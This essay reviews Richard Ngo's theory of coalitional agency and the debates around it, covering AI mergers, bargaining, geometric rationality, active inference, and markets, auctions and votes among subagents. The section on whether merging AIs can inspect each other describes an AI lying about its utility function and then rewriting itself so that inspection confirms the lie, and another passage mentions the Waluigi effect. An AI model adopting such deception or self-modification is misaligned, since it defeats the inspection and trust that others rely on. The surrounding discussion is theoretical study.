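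A coin toss between "all to Alice" and "all to Bob" has a similar problem. An expected utility maximizer can't prefer the toss to both results, because the average of two utilities is never above the higher one. The loser would also want to back out. Dai had encountered this problem in 2008 with two AIs, one that wants at least 60% of the universe turned into paperclips and one that wants the same share turned into staples. A merged AI with a summed utility function would pursue whichever goal was even slightly more likely to succeed, so the AI with the other goal would never agree to merge. Dai concluded that two rational AIs might agree to merge only if the merged AI were irrational by the standard theory.

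### Procedures instead of a shared utility function

Ngo proposes that agents who can't guarantee each other's honesty should merge into an incentive-compatible decision procedure, one in which each participant does best by being honest and following the rules. His main example is "I cut, you choose". Alice cuts the cake and Bob takes whichever piece he likes. If she values the two pieces equally, she gets half by her own measure whichever one he takes. Neither needs to know the other's utilities, and no third party has to add them up.

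The example works best when Alice knows little about Bob, because if she knows his tastes, cutting the cake evenly may not be best for her. Suppose half the cake is chocolate and half vanilla, she likes both, and she knows that he cares only about chocolate. She can cut off a piece with 51% of the chocolate and no vanilla. Bob will take it, leaving her with almost three quarters of the cake.

Ngo lists several simple procedures that would work for more than dividing a cake. Each subagent could control one type of decision, or the coalition could pick a subagent at random for each decision. The subagents could vote between two options, which gives nobody a reason to vote for the one they like less. With three options, a voter may do better by backing a second choice that can win. One subagent could also choose which of the others decides, or the coalition could use different methods for different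 types of decision. All of these give the members some control over problems they didn't foresee when they joined.

Ngo compares four forms a merged agent could take. One is a full policy, which specifies in advance what to do in every possible situation. It can be Pareto-optimal, meaning nobody could do better without someone else doing worse, but only for the situations it covers.

| Merged agent | Advantages | Disadvantages |
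|---|---|---|
| Full policy | Pareto-optimal | Gives no answer to new problems |
| Expected utility maximizer | Obeys the standard axioms | Inflexible, with no recipe for building it from its members |
| Decision procedure | Flexible, and members can build it | Open to manipulation and hard to reason about |
| Incentive-compatible procedure | Flexible, buildable and stable when members act strategically | Hard to design or reason about |

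Both kinds of procedure are hard to reason about because they don't necessarily have beliefs or goals of their own. You can predict an expected utility maximizer from its goals and beliefs, but a voting rule only turns its voters' preferences into a decision. Ngo hopes that more elaborate procedures, built from markets, auctions and votes, will give the group as a whole something like beliefs and goals.

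The members still have to agree on a procedure. Bargaining theory usually concerns outcomes, such as how many cakes each party gets. John Nash's solution, the best known, maximizes the product of the parties' gains over having no deal. If Alice and Bob get nothing without a deal, the product is *a*(10 − *a*), which is highest at five cakes each. Nash's rule therefore selects only the equal split, which no weighted sum of linear utilities does. But agents with many decisions ahead can't bargain over every outcome, because they can't list all the situations they will face. Ngo suggests that they use the same theory to bargain over procedures instead. He knew of little work on this, and would like to find classes of procedures in which agents can easily tell which one is close to the ideal bargain.

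### Garrabrant's case against the independence axiom

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that any agent whose preferences satisfy a few axioms behaves like an expected utility maximizer. One of these axioms is independence. If you prefer B to A, you should also prefer "C with probability *p*, otherwise B" to "C with probability *p*, otherwise A". The chance of C is the same in both gambles, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

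Scott Garrabrant rejects this axiom with a story about a married couple. Alice prefers Atlanta and Bob prefers Boston. Bob's preference is stronger, so they would choose Boston. But there is an 80% chance that Bob will get a job in California, which he would love and Alice would find about as good as Boston. They agree to move to California if he gets the job and to Atlanta if he doesn't, because Bob already does so well in the more likely case. The chance of moving to California has switched their choice from Boston to Atlanta.

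Garrabrant's theory, geometric rationality, allows this. It works out each member's expected utility and then takes the geometric average across members, which for two members with equal weights is the square root of the product. His story has no numbers, but these fit it:

| | Atlanta | Boston | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Bob | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Without California, the product of Alice's and Bob's utilities is 12 for Atlanta and 20 for Boston, so Boston wins. With an 80% chance of California and Atlanta as the fallback, Alice expects 4.4 and Bob 8.4, a product of 36.96. With Boston as the fallback, they expect 4 and 9, and the product is only 36, so Atlanta wins. The sum of their utilities is higher with Boston in both cases.

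A standard objection is that such a couple would lose money. After Bob fails to get the job, someone could offer to move them to Boston for a penny, and since they prefer Boston to Atlanta, they should pay. Garrabrant answers that they would refuse, because they keep to the policy they chose before hearing the news, as updateless decision theory recommends. *On The Independence Axiom* likewise argues that an agent can drop independence without becoming exploitable.

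The policy avoids exploitation but still has a drawback. The philosopher Cibinel notes that, given some weak assumptions, two principles together require a group to add up its members' utilities. The first is that the group prefers an option if every member expects to be better off with it, and the second is that it prefers an option that turns out better in some circumstances and worse in none. The couple breaks the second principle. If Bob gets the job, both policies lead to California, and if he doesn't, the couple would choose Boston were it not for their policy. Someone who finds that principle obvious therefore has a reason to reject geometric rationality.

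One commenter thought Bob could go to Boston and compensate Alice. Garrabrant agreed that a couple who can freely transfer utility at a fixed rate should maximize the sum, but he had deliberately chosen a decision too big for such transfers. Another commenter suggested an ordinary utility function that scores "Atlanta after missing the job" differently from "Atlanta when there was never a job". This makes the choices consistent, but the scores would have to change with the odds, because with the numbers above, the couple picks Atlanta as the fallback only if the chance of California is over 50%.

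Ngo borrows Garrabrant's idea that rational agents should be able to lock in values such as fairness through earlier agreements, even hypothetical ones. Garrabrant says this work lacks a solid theoretical basis. So a coalition can coherently drop the independence axiom, but Garrabrant's story doesn't show that this is the rational choice.

### The Pareto objection

Critics of Ngo's post asked why rational parties would settle for an inefficient merger. If two AIs are about to merge and some other merger would be better for both, they should choose that one. They should therefore end up on the Pareto frontier, where neither party can do better without the other doing worse. Because the parties can also use lotteries, any point on this frontier maximizes some weighted sum of their utilities. A merger that reaches the frontier is then an expected utility maximizer, in line with Harsanyi's theorem.

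The weights don't always determine the outcome. With ten cakes and linear utilities, the frontier is a straight line from "all to Alice" to "all to Bob", and every point on it gets the same score under equal weights. The commenter who raised the objection suggested that the AIs toss a weighted coin and become a maximizer for one end of the line. Abhimanyu Pallavi Sudhir, a doctoral student in computer science, asked why they wouldn't just use the equal weights. The commenter replied that each party wants the particular point it bargained for. But he expected realistic agents to have more complicated preferences and a curved frontier, so they wouldn't need a coin.

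Ngo answered with the example of a marriage in which each spouse makes some of the decisions. Their actions may sometimes conflict because they haven't had a chance to talk, so they fall short of the Pareto frontier. They could reach it by making one spouse a dictator who gives the other's wishes an agreed weight. But once in power, the dictator would have no reason to keep counting those wishes, so the other spouse would refuse. Ngo thinks countries accept the waste of democratic competition for the same reason.

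Ngo was therefore considering only mergers that the parties can construct by consulting the existing agents, not every merger that an outside designer could imagine. Under that restriction, building one consistent agent often means giving someone more power than the others would accept. Ngo concluded that rationality needs a different standard here from Pareto optimality. His argument doesn't require that conclusion, because the parties can still look for the best merger open to them and call a merger inefficient only if a better one is available.

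Another critic thought coalitions would be unstable, because the subagents might agree to pick a leader at random and so become an ordinary maximizer. Ngo replied that picking a leader at random is very far from the Pareto frontier. If two parties with square-root utilities have ten cakes, a random leader who takes everything gives each an expected utility of about 1.58, while sharing equally gives each about 2.24. With linear utilities, both options are worth five cakes to each party, so Ngo's reply depends on diminishing returns.

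### Can the parties inspect each other?

Dai offered a way for AIs to merge without trusting anyone, called secure joint construction and credited to Tim Freeman. Two AIs agree on the program for a new AI and build it together, each checking that it runs that program. They then hand over their resources to it and shut down, so neither survives to break the deal and become a dictator. In an older discussion of the idea, it was meant to replace courts, and the AIs would still have to bargain over the terms.

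Ngo thought this solved the problem only for AIs whose programs contain an explicit utility function. If an AI is a neural network that nobody can interpret, the parties don't know what to combine. Even an AI with an explicit function could manipulate the outcome. Suppose it demands more cake, claiming that it gets very angry without it. This may start as a lie, but the AI could then rewrite itself so that it really does get angry. Inspection would confirm the claim, and the AI would get the extra cake.

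Dai replied that the merger should then use each AI's real utility function, as it was before any rewriting. The parties could infer it from records of how each AI was trained, and a superintelligence would probably have a good guess anyway. Ngo was unconvinced, because AIs get better at deceiving as they get better at detecting deception, and a change in an AI's behaviour might be sincere or just better concealment. He added that if the AIs could read each other's goals this reliably, they wouldn't need the construction to prove them.

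This last point skips a step. Building a successor together stops a party from breaking its promises, but merely knowing what that party wants doesn't. Even with full information, then, the marriage example shows why nobody would accept a dictator. If the parties can also build their successor together, that obstacle disappears and the Pareto objection succeeds, provided they agree on the probabilities. With private information, building together ensures that the new AI follows the agreed program, but not that the program reflects what the parties wanted before bargaining, so Ngo's objection stands.

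A commenter then suggested that AIs might learn to let each other inspect them, each on condition that the other does the same. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union knowingly left some of each other's spies in place so that the spies could report that a false alarm was not a real attack. AIs that could prove their honesty this way would reach the best deal instead of a second-best one. Ngo did not answer the suggestion. Inspection would not prevent the trick with the angry AI unless it also covered the AI's past. How far Ngo's argument applies to future AIs depends on whether they can show each other their goals and the history of those goals.

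Ngo argues that how easily agents can merge depends more on whether others can read their goals than on whether they maximize expected utility. Royal marriages could join countries, as in the unification of Spain, because they reduced each country's messy interests to the fairly simple interests of its rulers. A merger that served the interests of each whole country would have been much harder to arrange.

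### The revelation-principle objection

Sudhir used the revelation principle from economics to object that calling coalitional agents incentive-compatible procedures excludes nothing. Suppose a procedure divides cakes according to how hungry people say they are, and Alice always doubles her answer. You could replace it with a procedure that asks for her true hunger and doubles the number for her. The cakes would be divided the same way, but Alice would have no reason to lie. Any procedure becomes incentive-compatible if you count the participants' own strategies as part of it. According to *Beyond Hurwicz* (2026), Roger Myerson showed in 1979 that this conversion works under certain conditions.

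Ngo did not reply to the objection under the post. The objection does weaken his slogan, since even a group of liars has an honest equivalent, but the revelation principle doesn't make every outcome achievable. The earlier deal, which gives the whole budget to whoever is cheaper to supply, is an example. If each party alone knows its own cost, one party's cost is no guide to the other's, and nobody can punish a false report, then each party would claim to be cheap. No cleverer procedure can produce the same allocation, because the revelation principle implies that an honest version would then exist too. With private information, incentive compatibility therefore rules out some outcomes that a fully informed designer could have arranged. The honest version of a procedure also needs someone the members trust to apply their strategies for them, and separate agents may have no such person.

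Sudhir also accused Ngo of confusing outcomes with mechanisms. He argued that a weighted sum describes a good result, and that nobody proposes to reach it just by asking people for their utilities. Markets can reach it if competition is perfect, transactions cost nothing and nobody has information that the others lack. Sudhir would define a coalitional agent as a procedure with Pareto-efficient outcomes, and would say that any friction among the members makes the group less of an agent. But markets meet his standard only when there is no private information, which is the problem that worries Ngo. Ngo also considers a democracy slowed by distrust a typical agent, while Sudhir's definition would make it a poor example of one.

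## Can one theory describe the parts of a mind, a person and a state?

Ngo wants a scale-free theory, which would use the same concepts to describe countries, people and the parts of a mind. If agents merge into a voting rule, a theory needs different concepts for the group and its members, because a voting rule has no beliefs or goals of its own.

Ngo expects such a theory to exist because he sees many similarities in how agents work at these levels. He hasn't set them out systematically, so for now this is a hunch. The similarity he uses most is internal conflict. People, companies and states all contain factions that want different things, and a theory that ignores internal conflict at any level can't be scale-free.

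### Earlier versions of the idea

In *Society of Mind*, Minsky explained intelligence through small processes that are each too simple to think, so the parts at the lowest levels aren't agents. In *Hierarchical Agency* (2024), Jan Kulveit asked for a stricter theory, in which the objects at every level are of the same mathematical type. A model in which agents vote and the vote produces a "contract" doesn't meet this requirement, because a contract isn't an agent. Kulveit also wants the mathematics to cover conflict between levels, as when a group gains agency at the expense of its members. He compares the subject to strategy before game theory, when people knew a lot about conflict in war and in board games but had no common mathematics for it.

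Kulveit does not yet have a satisfactory way to say when a group counts as an agent, but uses a test from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A group passes if treating it as something with beliefs and desires helps to predict it. An ant colony probably passes, but a crowd in a shopping mall doesn't. A reviewer of the post tried a more exact test, in which a choice shows intent if some set of beliefs and goals would make it the single best option. By this test, two players can each show intent even if the pair doesn't. Suppose each tosses a coin to choose heads or tails. Each may have a good reason to toss, such as expecting the opponent to outguess any fixed choice. But no shared goal makes two tosses better than every fixed pair of choices, because the expected result of tossing is an average of the results of those pairs.

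Ngo's subagents also resemble the "shards" of shard theory, which describes human values as sets of rules of thumb, shaped by past rewards and activated by particular situations. Ngo thinks this suits only fairly simple subagents, because many important ones are so sophisticated that any description of them would also describe a whole human. Another reader thought that subagents overlap too much for markets or votes to be the natural way to coordinate them. One subagent might consist of parts C, D and E and another of C, E and F, and the shared parts could already make them cooperate. Ngo saw no conflict between this overlap and voting, because subagents that vote on a goal will probably settle on one that most of them can understand, and therefore on something they share.

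### Active inference

Ngo starts from active inference to describe a single agent. In AXRP's *Understanding Agency with Jan Kulveit* (2024), Kulveit describes it as a very ambitious field whose proponents claim to explain agency in living systems generally, and he names the neuroscientist Karl Friston as one of its founders.

It builds on predictive coding, which models the brain as a stack of layers. The lowest layer predicts the signals from the senses, and each higher layer predicts the one below in more abstract terms, from lines and shapes up to dogs and then animals in general. Perception reconciles the predictions sent down the stack with the errors sent back up. Ngo's example is a picture that looks meaningless until someone says there is a dog in it. The expectation then keeps influencing the lower layers until they detect the dog, and afterwards the viewer can't unsee it.

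Active inference explains action in the same way. When a prediction and an observation disagree, the agent can change either the prediction or the world. If the prediction "my hand is on the cup" is firm enough, it overrides the default state of the motor neurons, and the hand moves. One reader noted that if firm predictions count as goals, then so do many addictions and biases, including those a person would rather not have.

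Treating the logarithm of each predicted probability as a utility translates the theory into expected utility. Suppose an agent's goal gives a probability of 0.8 to being warm and 0.2 to being cold. The natural logarithms are about −0.22 and −1.61. A plan that leads to warmth 90% of the time scores 0.9 × (−0.22) + 0.1 × (−1.61), or about −0.36. A plan that leads to warmth half the time scores about −0.92, so the agent picks the more reliable plan.

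Ngo makes this translation by setting aside the value of information. In the full theory, a plan also scores higher the more the agent expects to learn from it. If two routes lead home equally reliably and one goes through an unfamiliar street, the unfamiliar route scores higher in the full theory, but the two tie on the logarithms alone. An expected utility maximizer also seeks information, but only when it might improve a later choice, so the translation leaves out curiosity for its own sake.

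Ngo thinks active inference lacks an account of politics inside the agent. Theorists can describe two utility maximizers bargaining with each other, but as far as he knows, nobody can yet describe two goals bargaining within one active inference agent. The theory treats an agent's parts as cooperative and allows for strategic behavior only between agents, so it treats the level of the agent as special. But the biggest obstacle to a goal is often another goal, so any goal that can learn from experience will learn to avoid such conflicts or win them.

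### Markets, auctions and votes

When subagents make different predictions, the standard method is to average the predictions, giving more weight to the more confident subagents. This rewards subagents for misreporting what they believe. For example, if two subagents with equal weight put the chance of rain at 40% and 80%, the average is 60%, but the first can bring it down to 40% by reporting 0%. Ngo wants to replace such averages with procedures that reward honest reports.

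For beliefs, he suggests a prediction market, in which a share in a statement pays 1 if the statement turns out to be true. A subagent that gives rain a 70% chance will buy at 0.60 and expect to gain 0.10 per share. If "rain" costs 0.60 and "no rain" costs 0.50, a trader can sell one of each for 1.10, pay out 1 either way, and keep the difference. Such trades push the prices towards consistency. Garrabrant induction (also called logical induction) models this process, but its traders care only about their winnings. A subagent that also cares what the whole agent does might lose money on purpose, for example by bidding up the price of "rain" so that the agent doesn't go for a walk.

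Ngo doesn't think a prediction market can choose actions, because someone can profit by predicting any part of a complex plan, but someone who wants the plan to happen needs control over every part. He therefore suggests an auction, citing a framework that he credits to "Demski et al.", though its first author is Caspar Oesterheld. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions and consults many hypotheses. Each hypothesis recommends an option and bids the reward it promises. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation, and that bidder pays its bid and receives the actual reward. No hypothesis can bid more than it owns, so those that promise too much go broke. Each also gets an allowance that shrinks over time but has no limit in total, so even a discredited hypothesis can eventually bid again.

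Oesterheld and colleagues proved that such an agent can handle a choice that an all-knowing agent cannot. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program would choose the safe option, and 0 otherwise. An all-knowing agent would know its choice in advance and always prefer the option it was not going to choose. The auction agent learns to take the safe option almost always. Two auction agents can also learn to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, although other outcomes are possible.

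These results hold only in the long run, for agents that care only about the current decision. They also don't show that strategic subagents would bid honestly. Ngo argues that a rational subagent never bids more than the reward it expects, but it may well bid less. If it expects 0.8 and its strongest rival bids 0.5, a bid of 0.51 earns it 0.29, while an honest bid of 0.8 earns nothing. In a one-off auction, charging the winner the runner-up's bid would remove the incentive to underbid. A reader pointed out that a subagent could also overbid now to mislead rivals and profit later.

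An auction also needs a reward to distribute, and subagents may disagree about what deserves one. Prediction markets don't help, because no later observation shows who was right about values. Ngo proposes a vote, following *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (Newberry and Ord, 2021). Newberry and Ord suggest that someone unsure which moral theory is true imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to that person's confidence in it. The delegates bargain and then vote. They expect a lottery in which each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a small minority has something to trade. In their example, a diner has 40% confidence in a theory that recommends pork pie. The other theories all forbid pork, and one of them, in which the diner has 10% confidence, also forbids clams. The parliament would probably choose lentil curry,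 which few delegates rank first but none strongly opposes.

In Newberry and Ord's version, the delegates believe that a lottery decides the outcome, but the option with the most votes wins, which avoids freak results. They admit that real delegates would see through this over time, and subagents that learn from experience presumably would too. Ngo uses a real lottery. Its randomness avoids Arrow's theorem, which says that no non-random way of combining rankings of three or more options meets a short list of fairness conditions. The lottery also produces probabilities, as a goal does in active inference, so the agent can judge a plan by how closely its results match those probabilities.

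Ngo also likes the lottery because it encourages subagents to form coalitions around compromises. Neither he nor Newberry and Ord give numbers, but an invented example shows the attraction and a weakness. Two subagents have one vote each, and each values its own favourite at 1, the other's favourite at 0 and a compromise at 0.7. If both vote for their favourites, each expects 0.5, and if both vote for the compromise, each gets 0.7. But if they agree on the compromise and one votes for its favourite anyway, that subagent has an even chance of 1 or 0.7, an average of 0.85, and the other expects only 0.35. A subagent also does better by breaking the agreement if the other breaks it, since it then expects 0.5 instead of 0.35.

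The compromise therefore needs enforcement, and Ngo has not yet explained what would make subagents keep their agreements. A random ballot encourages honesty because a voter always does best by backing its favourite, but the same incentive undermines the coalitions he hopes for. The drawback he mentions is that subagents have a reason to start from extreme positions to win bigger concessions.

### The coalitional agency hypothesis

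The coalitional agency hypothesis connects markets, auctions and votes to Ngo's account of mergers. Under this hypothesis, utility maximizers that bargained over a decision procedure in idealized conditions would in many cases arrive at something like the modified active inference agent. The group's beliefs would be its market prices, and its goals would be the results of its votes. If so, the group could in turn join a larger group, as Kulveit wants a theory to allow.

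In support, Ngo cites Andrew Critch's work on two players with different beliefs who build a machine to act for them both. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017), Critch asked which policies are Pareto-optimal when each player judges them by their own beliefs. Under such a policy, the machine multiplies each player's weight by the probability that player gave to what the machine then observes. Suppose two players start with equal weights, and one gives rain an 80% chance while the other gives it 20%. If it rains, their weights become 80% and 20%. Both can accept this rule beforehand because each trusts their own forecast.

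Ngo takes the result as evidence that bargaining leads to prediction markets by default. Influence does work like money staked on a forecast. But Critch assumes that the players know each other's beliefs, which rules out the lying that made Ngo want markets. The proof also treats the machine as a single expected utility maximizer that is unsure which player's world it is in. So it supports the older picture of a merger at least as well as Ngo's, and it doesn't lead to auctions or votes.

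Ngo has since co-written a more formal treatment, *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025). It represents each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and an outcome's utility to an agent is the logarithm of the probability that agent assigns it. A group's distribution is a weighted geometric average of its members' distributions, rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. A member benefits if its expected utility is higher under the group's distribution than under its own.

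Suppose, with invented numbers, that two members each give 90% probability to the same outcome. One gives 9% and 1% to two other outcomes, and the other gives them 1% and 9%. The geometric average gives 93.75% to the outcome they agree on and about 3% to each of the others. Each member's expected utility rises from −0.36 to −0.32, because the group gives their shared outcome a higher probability than either did alone. An ordinary average would give 90%, 5% and 5%, and lower each member's expected utility to −0.45.

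Lee and colleagues proved that an ordinary average of the members' probabilities can never benefit one member without harming another. The same is true of a geometric average when there are only two possible outcomes, because the pooled probability lies between the members' own probabilities and the member with the most extreme view loses. An ordinary average amounts to letting a randomly chosen member decide, so the result counts against Ngo's random ballot unless the members make deals before they vote.

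Other theorems about how levels interact show that an agent can gain by joining a group while one of its own subagents loses, and that some agents can't form a group that benefits them all, however they are weighted. A theory could include these results and still be scale-free, but it couldn't assume that a coalition that benefits its members also benefits their subagents.

The paper also offers an explanation of the Waluigi effect. If training gives more weight to a well-behaved persona but keeps the model's overall behaviour close to what it was, something has to offset the change. If the other well-behaved personas keep their weight, a persona with opposite tendencies must gain some. According to a further theorem, for small changes, drawing out the bad persona and then suppressing it reduces bad behaviour more than just reinforcing the good one. Lee and colleagues call this a theoretical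 baseline and don't claim to have found such personas in a real model.

None of these theorems tests the coalitional agency hypothesis, because they start from a fixed averaging rule. Testing it would require letting agents bargain over the rule and observing what they choose. The paper also combines utilities as a weighted sum before converting them back into probabilities, although Ngo had criticized weighted sums as too inflexible for mergers.

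### Is one scale special?

Some readers doubt that a scale-free theory can be accurate, because evolution and training each favour one scale. An animal's organs live or die together, so evolution strongly favours cooperation between them, while the members of a community also compete. Communities where everyone knows each other can do without the bureaucracy that larger ones need. Developers mostly train language models one at a time, on text that reflects human minds, so AI may inherit the same bias towards the individual. Another reader expected an agent to plan only as far ahead as selection allows. For example, companies can make ten-year investments if no rival could bankrupt them within ten years.

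A common theory could still account for these differences by treating the degree to which members share a fate as a variable. It would then have to explain why politicians bargain with each other but organs such as kidneys don't. Michael Timothy Bennett (2024) sees more continuity in biology, where cells, organs, organisms and ecosystems all adapt and cells can cooperate with their neighbours. Bennett suggests that delegating control in this way helps explain why living things adapt with less data and energy than AI. This theory is separate from Ngo's hypothesis and doesn't test it, but it makes the search for a common theory seem more reasonable.

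A more basic doubt is whether agency is a single thing. In *Agency is not a natural kind* (2026), SJ Beard argues that it isn't a category that reflects how the world is. If so, Ngo may be looking for laws that govern things people have merely grouped together. One commenter objected that the post concentrates on coherent utility maximizers and neglects alternatives such as active inference. Beard clarified that the target was the loose, general sense of "agent" in AI safety, and agreed that more specific uses would probably avoid the problem. Ngo's use could be one of these if he makes his account precise.

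Another objection is about safety. People want a powerful AI to keep its goals when it learns new facts, and one reader thought this would be especially hard to guarantee for a coalition, because conflicts among imperfectly rational agents are messy and depend on details. The reader conceded that no rival theory of realistic agents guarantees it either. Someone else asked why goals should stay fixed if the agent endorses the process that changes them. *Is alignment reducible to becoming more coherent* (2025) acknowledges that a person may be a coalition, but proposes to construct one ideal utility function from the person's conflicting preferences. It suggests finding the dominant subagent and filling in the gaps in its preferences. This would give an AI a clearer target, but one subagent's preferences would represent the whole person.

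One reader thought the concept of a coalition was unnecessary, because a single agent could choose to listen to others and act as their coalition would want. Ngo compared this to dropping the concept of a company from economics because individuals could sign separate contracts with each other. In principle they could, but one personnel policy is easier to study than thousands of contracts, and it makes office politics visible. The reader replied that this is no reason to deny that individuals are agents. Ngo's analogy shows that coalitions are useful to study, but not that every agent is one.

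### The dispute over AIXI

The most detailed criticism is a defence of AIXI by a researcher who had heard Ngo speak at an agent foundations conference at Carnegie Mellon University. AIXI is an idealized single agent that weighs every computable explanation of its observations, favours the simpler ones, and picks the actions with the highest expected reward. No computer can run it in full, but many theorists use it as a standard of perfect intelligence. Ngo considers AIXI irrelevant to understanding realistic agents.

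The critic argued that useful agents without subagents are easy to build. A basic chess program searches through moves and scores positions by a fixed rule, and a rough approximation of AIXI can learn a variety of simple games from scratch. The critic also objected that if every agent consisted of smaller agents, the division would never end. Ngo agreed that it has to stop somewhere. At the bottom he would accept small utility maximizers, such as one that scores 1 if the hand picks up a cup within the next second, 0 if it doesn't and −10 if it knocks the cup over. This ends the division, but it also means that the claim that every agent consists of smaller agents can't be literally true.

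Ngo mainly argues that an agent is more robust when it listens to different parts of its mind. A planner may devise a clever scheme that another part expects to fail, based on experience, but can't fault in the planner's own terms. An agent that listens to both avoids mistakes that either would make alone, without first having to translate their concepts into a common language. The chess program Stockfish can ignore ordinary chess wisdom because it calculates so far ahead. Ngo thinks AIXI will become relevant only when agents can plan in the real world as precisely as Stockfish does in chess, which he places well beyond superintelligence.

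The critic replied that strong pressure to perform turns subagents into parts of a machine. The Portuguese man o' war, for example, is a colony of specialized organisms, but it behaves so much like one animal that people mistake it for a jellyfish. The critic also claimed that the best machine-learning systems don't look like coalitions, and that "mixture of experts" models, which send each input to a few of many sub-networks, weren't worth their cost. The claim about cost now looks wrong, since many leading open-weight models use the design. But the sub-networks don't have goals of their own, so their success is hardly evidence for Ngo's view.

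The two then tried to pin down their disagreement. The critic asked whether coalitions are just a robust way to behave like an agent with beliefs and goals, in which case Ngo's claim would be only about internal structure. Ngo said no, arguing that standard models of such agents can't learn new concepts, so nobody yet knows what it means for a realistic agent to approximate one. The critic later came to doubt that Bayesian reasoning, the basis of AIXI, is a complete theory of intelligence, partly because an agent inside the world may never have a hypothesis that contains the whole truth, but was still not convinced that coalitional agency was the right replacement.
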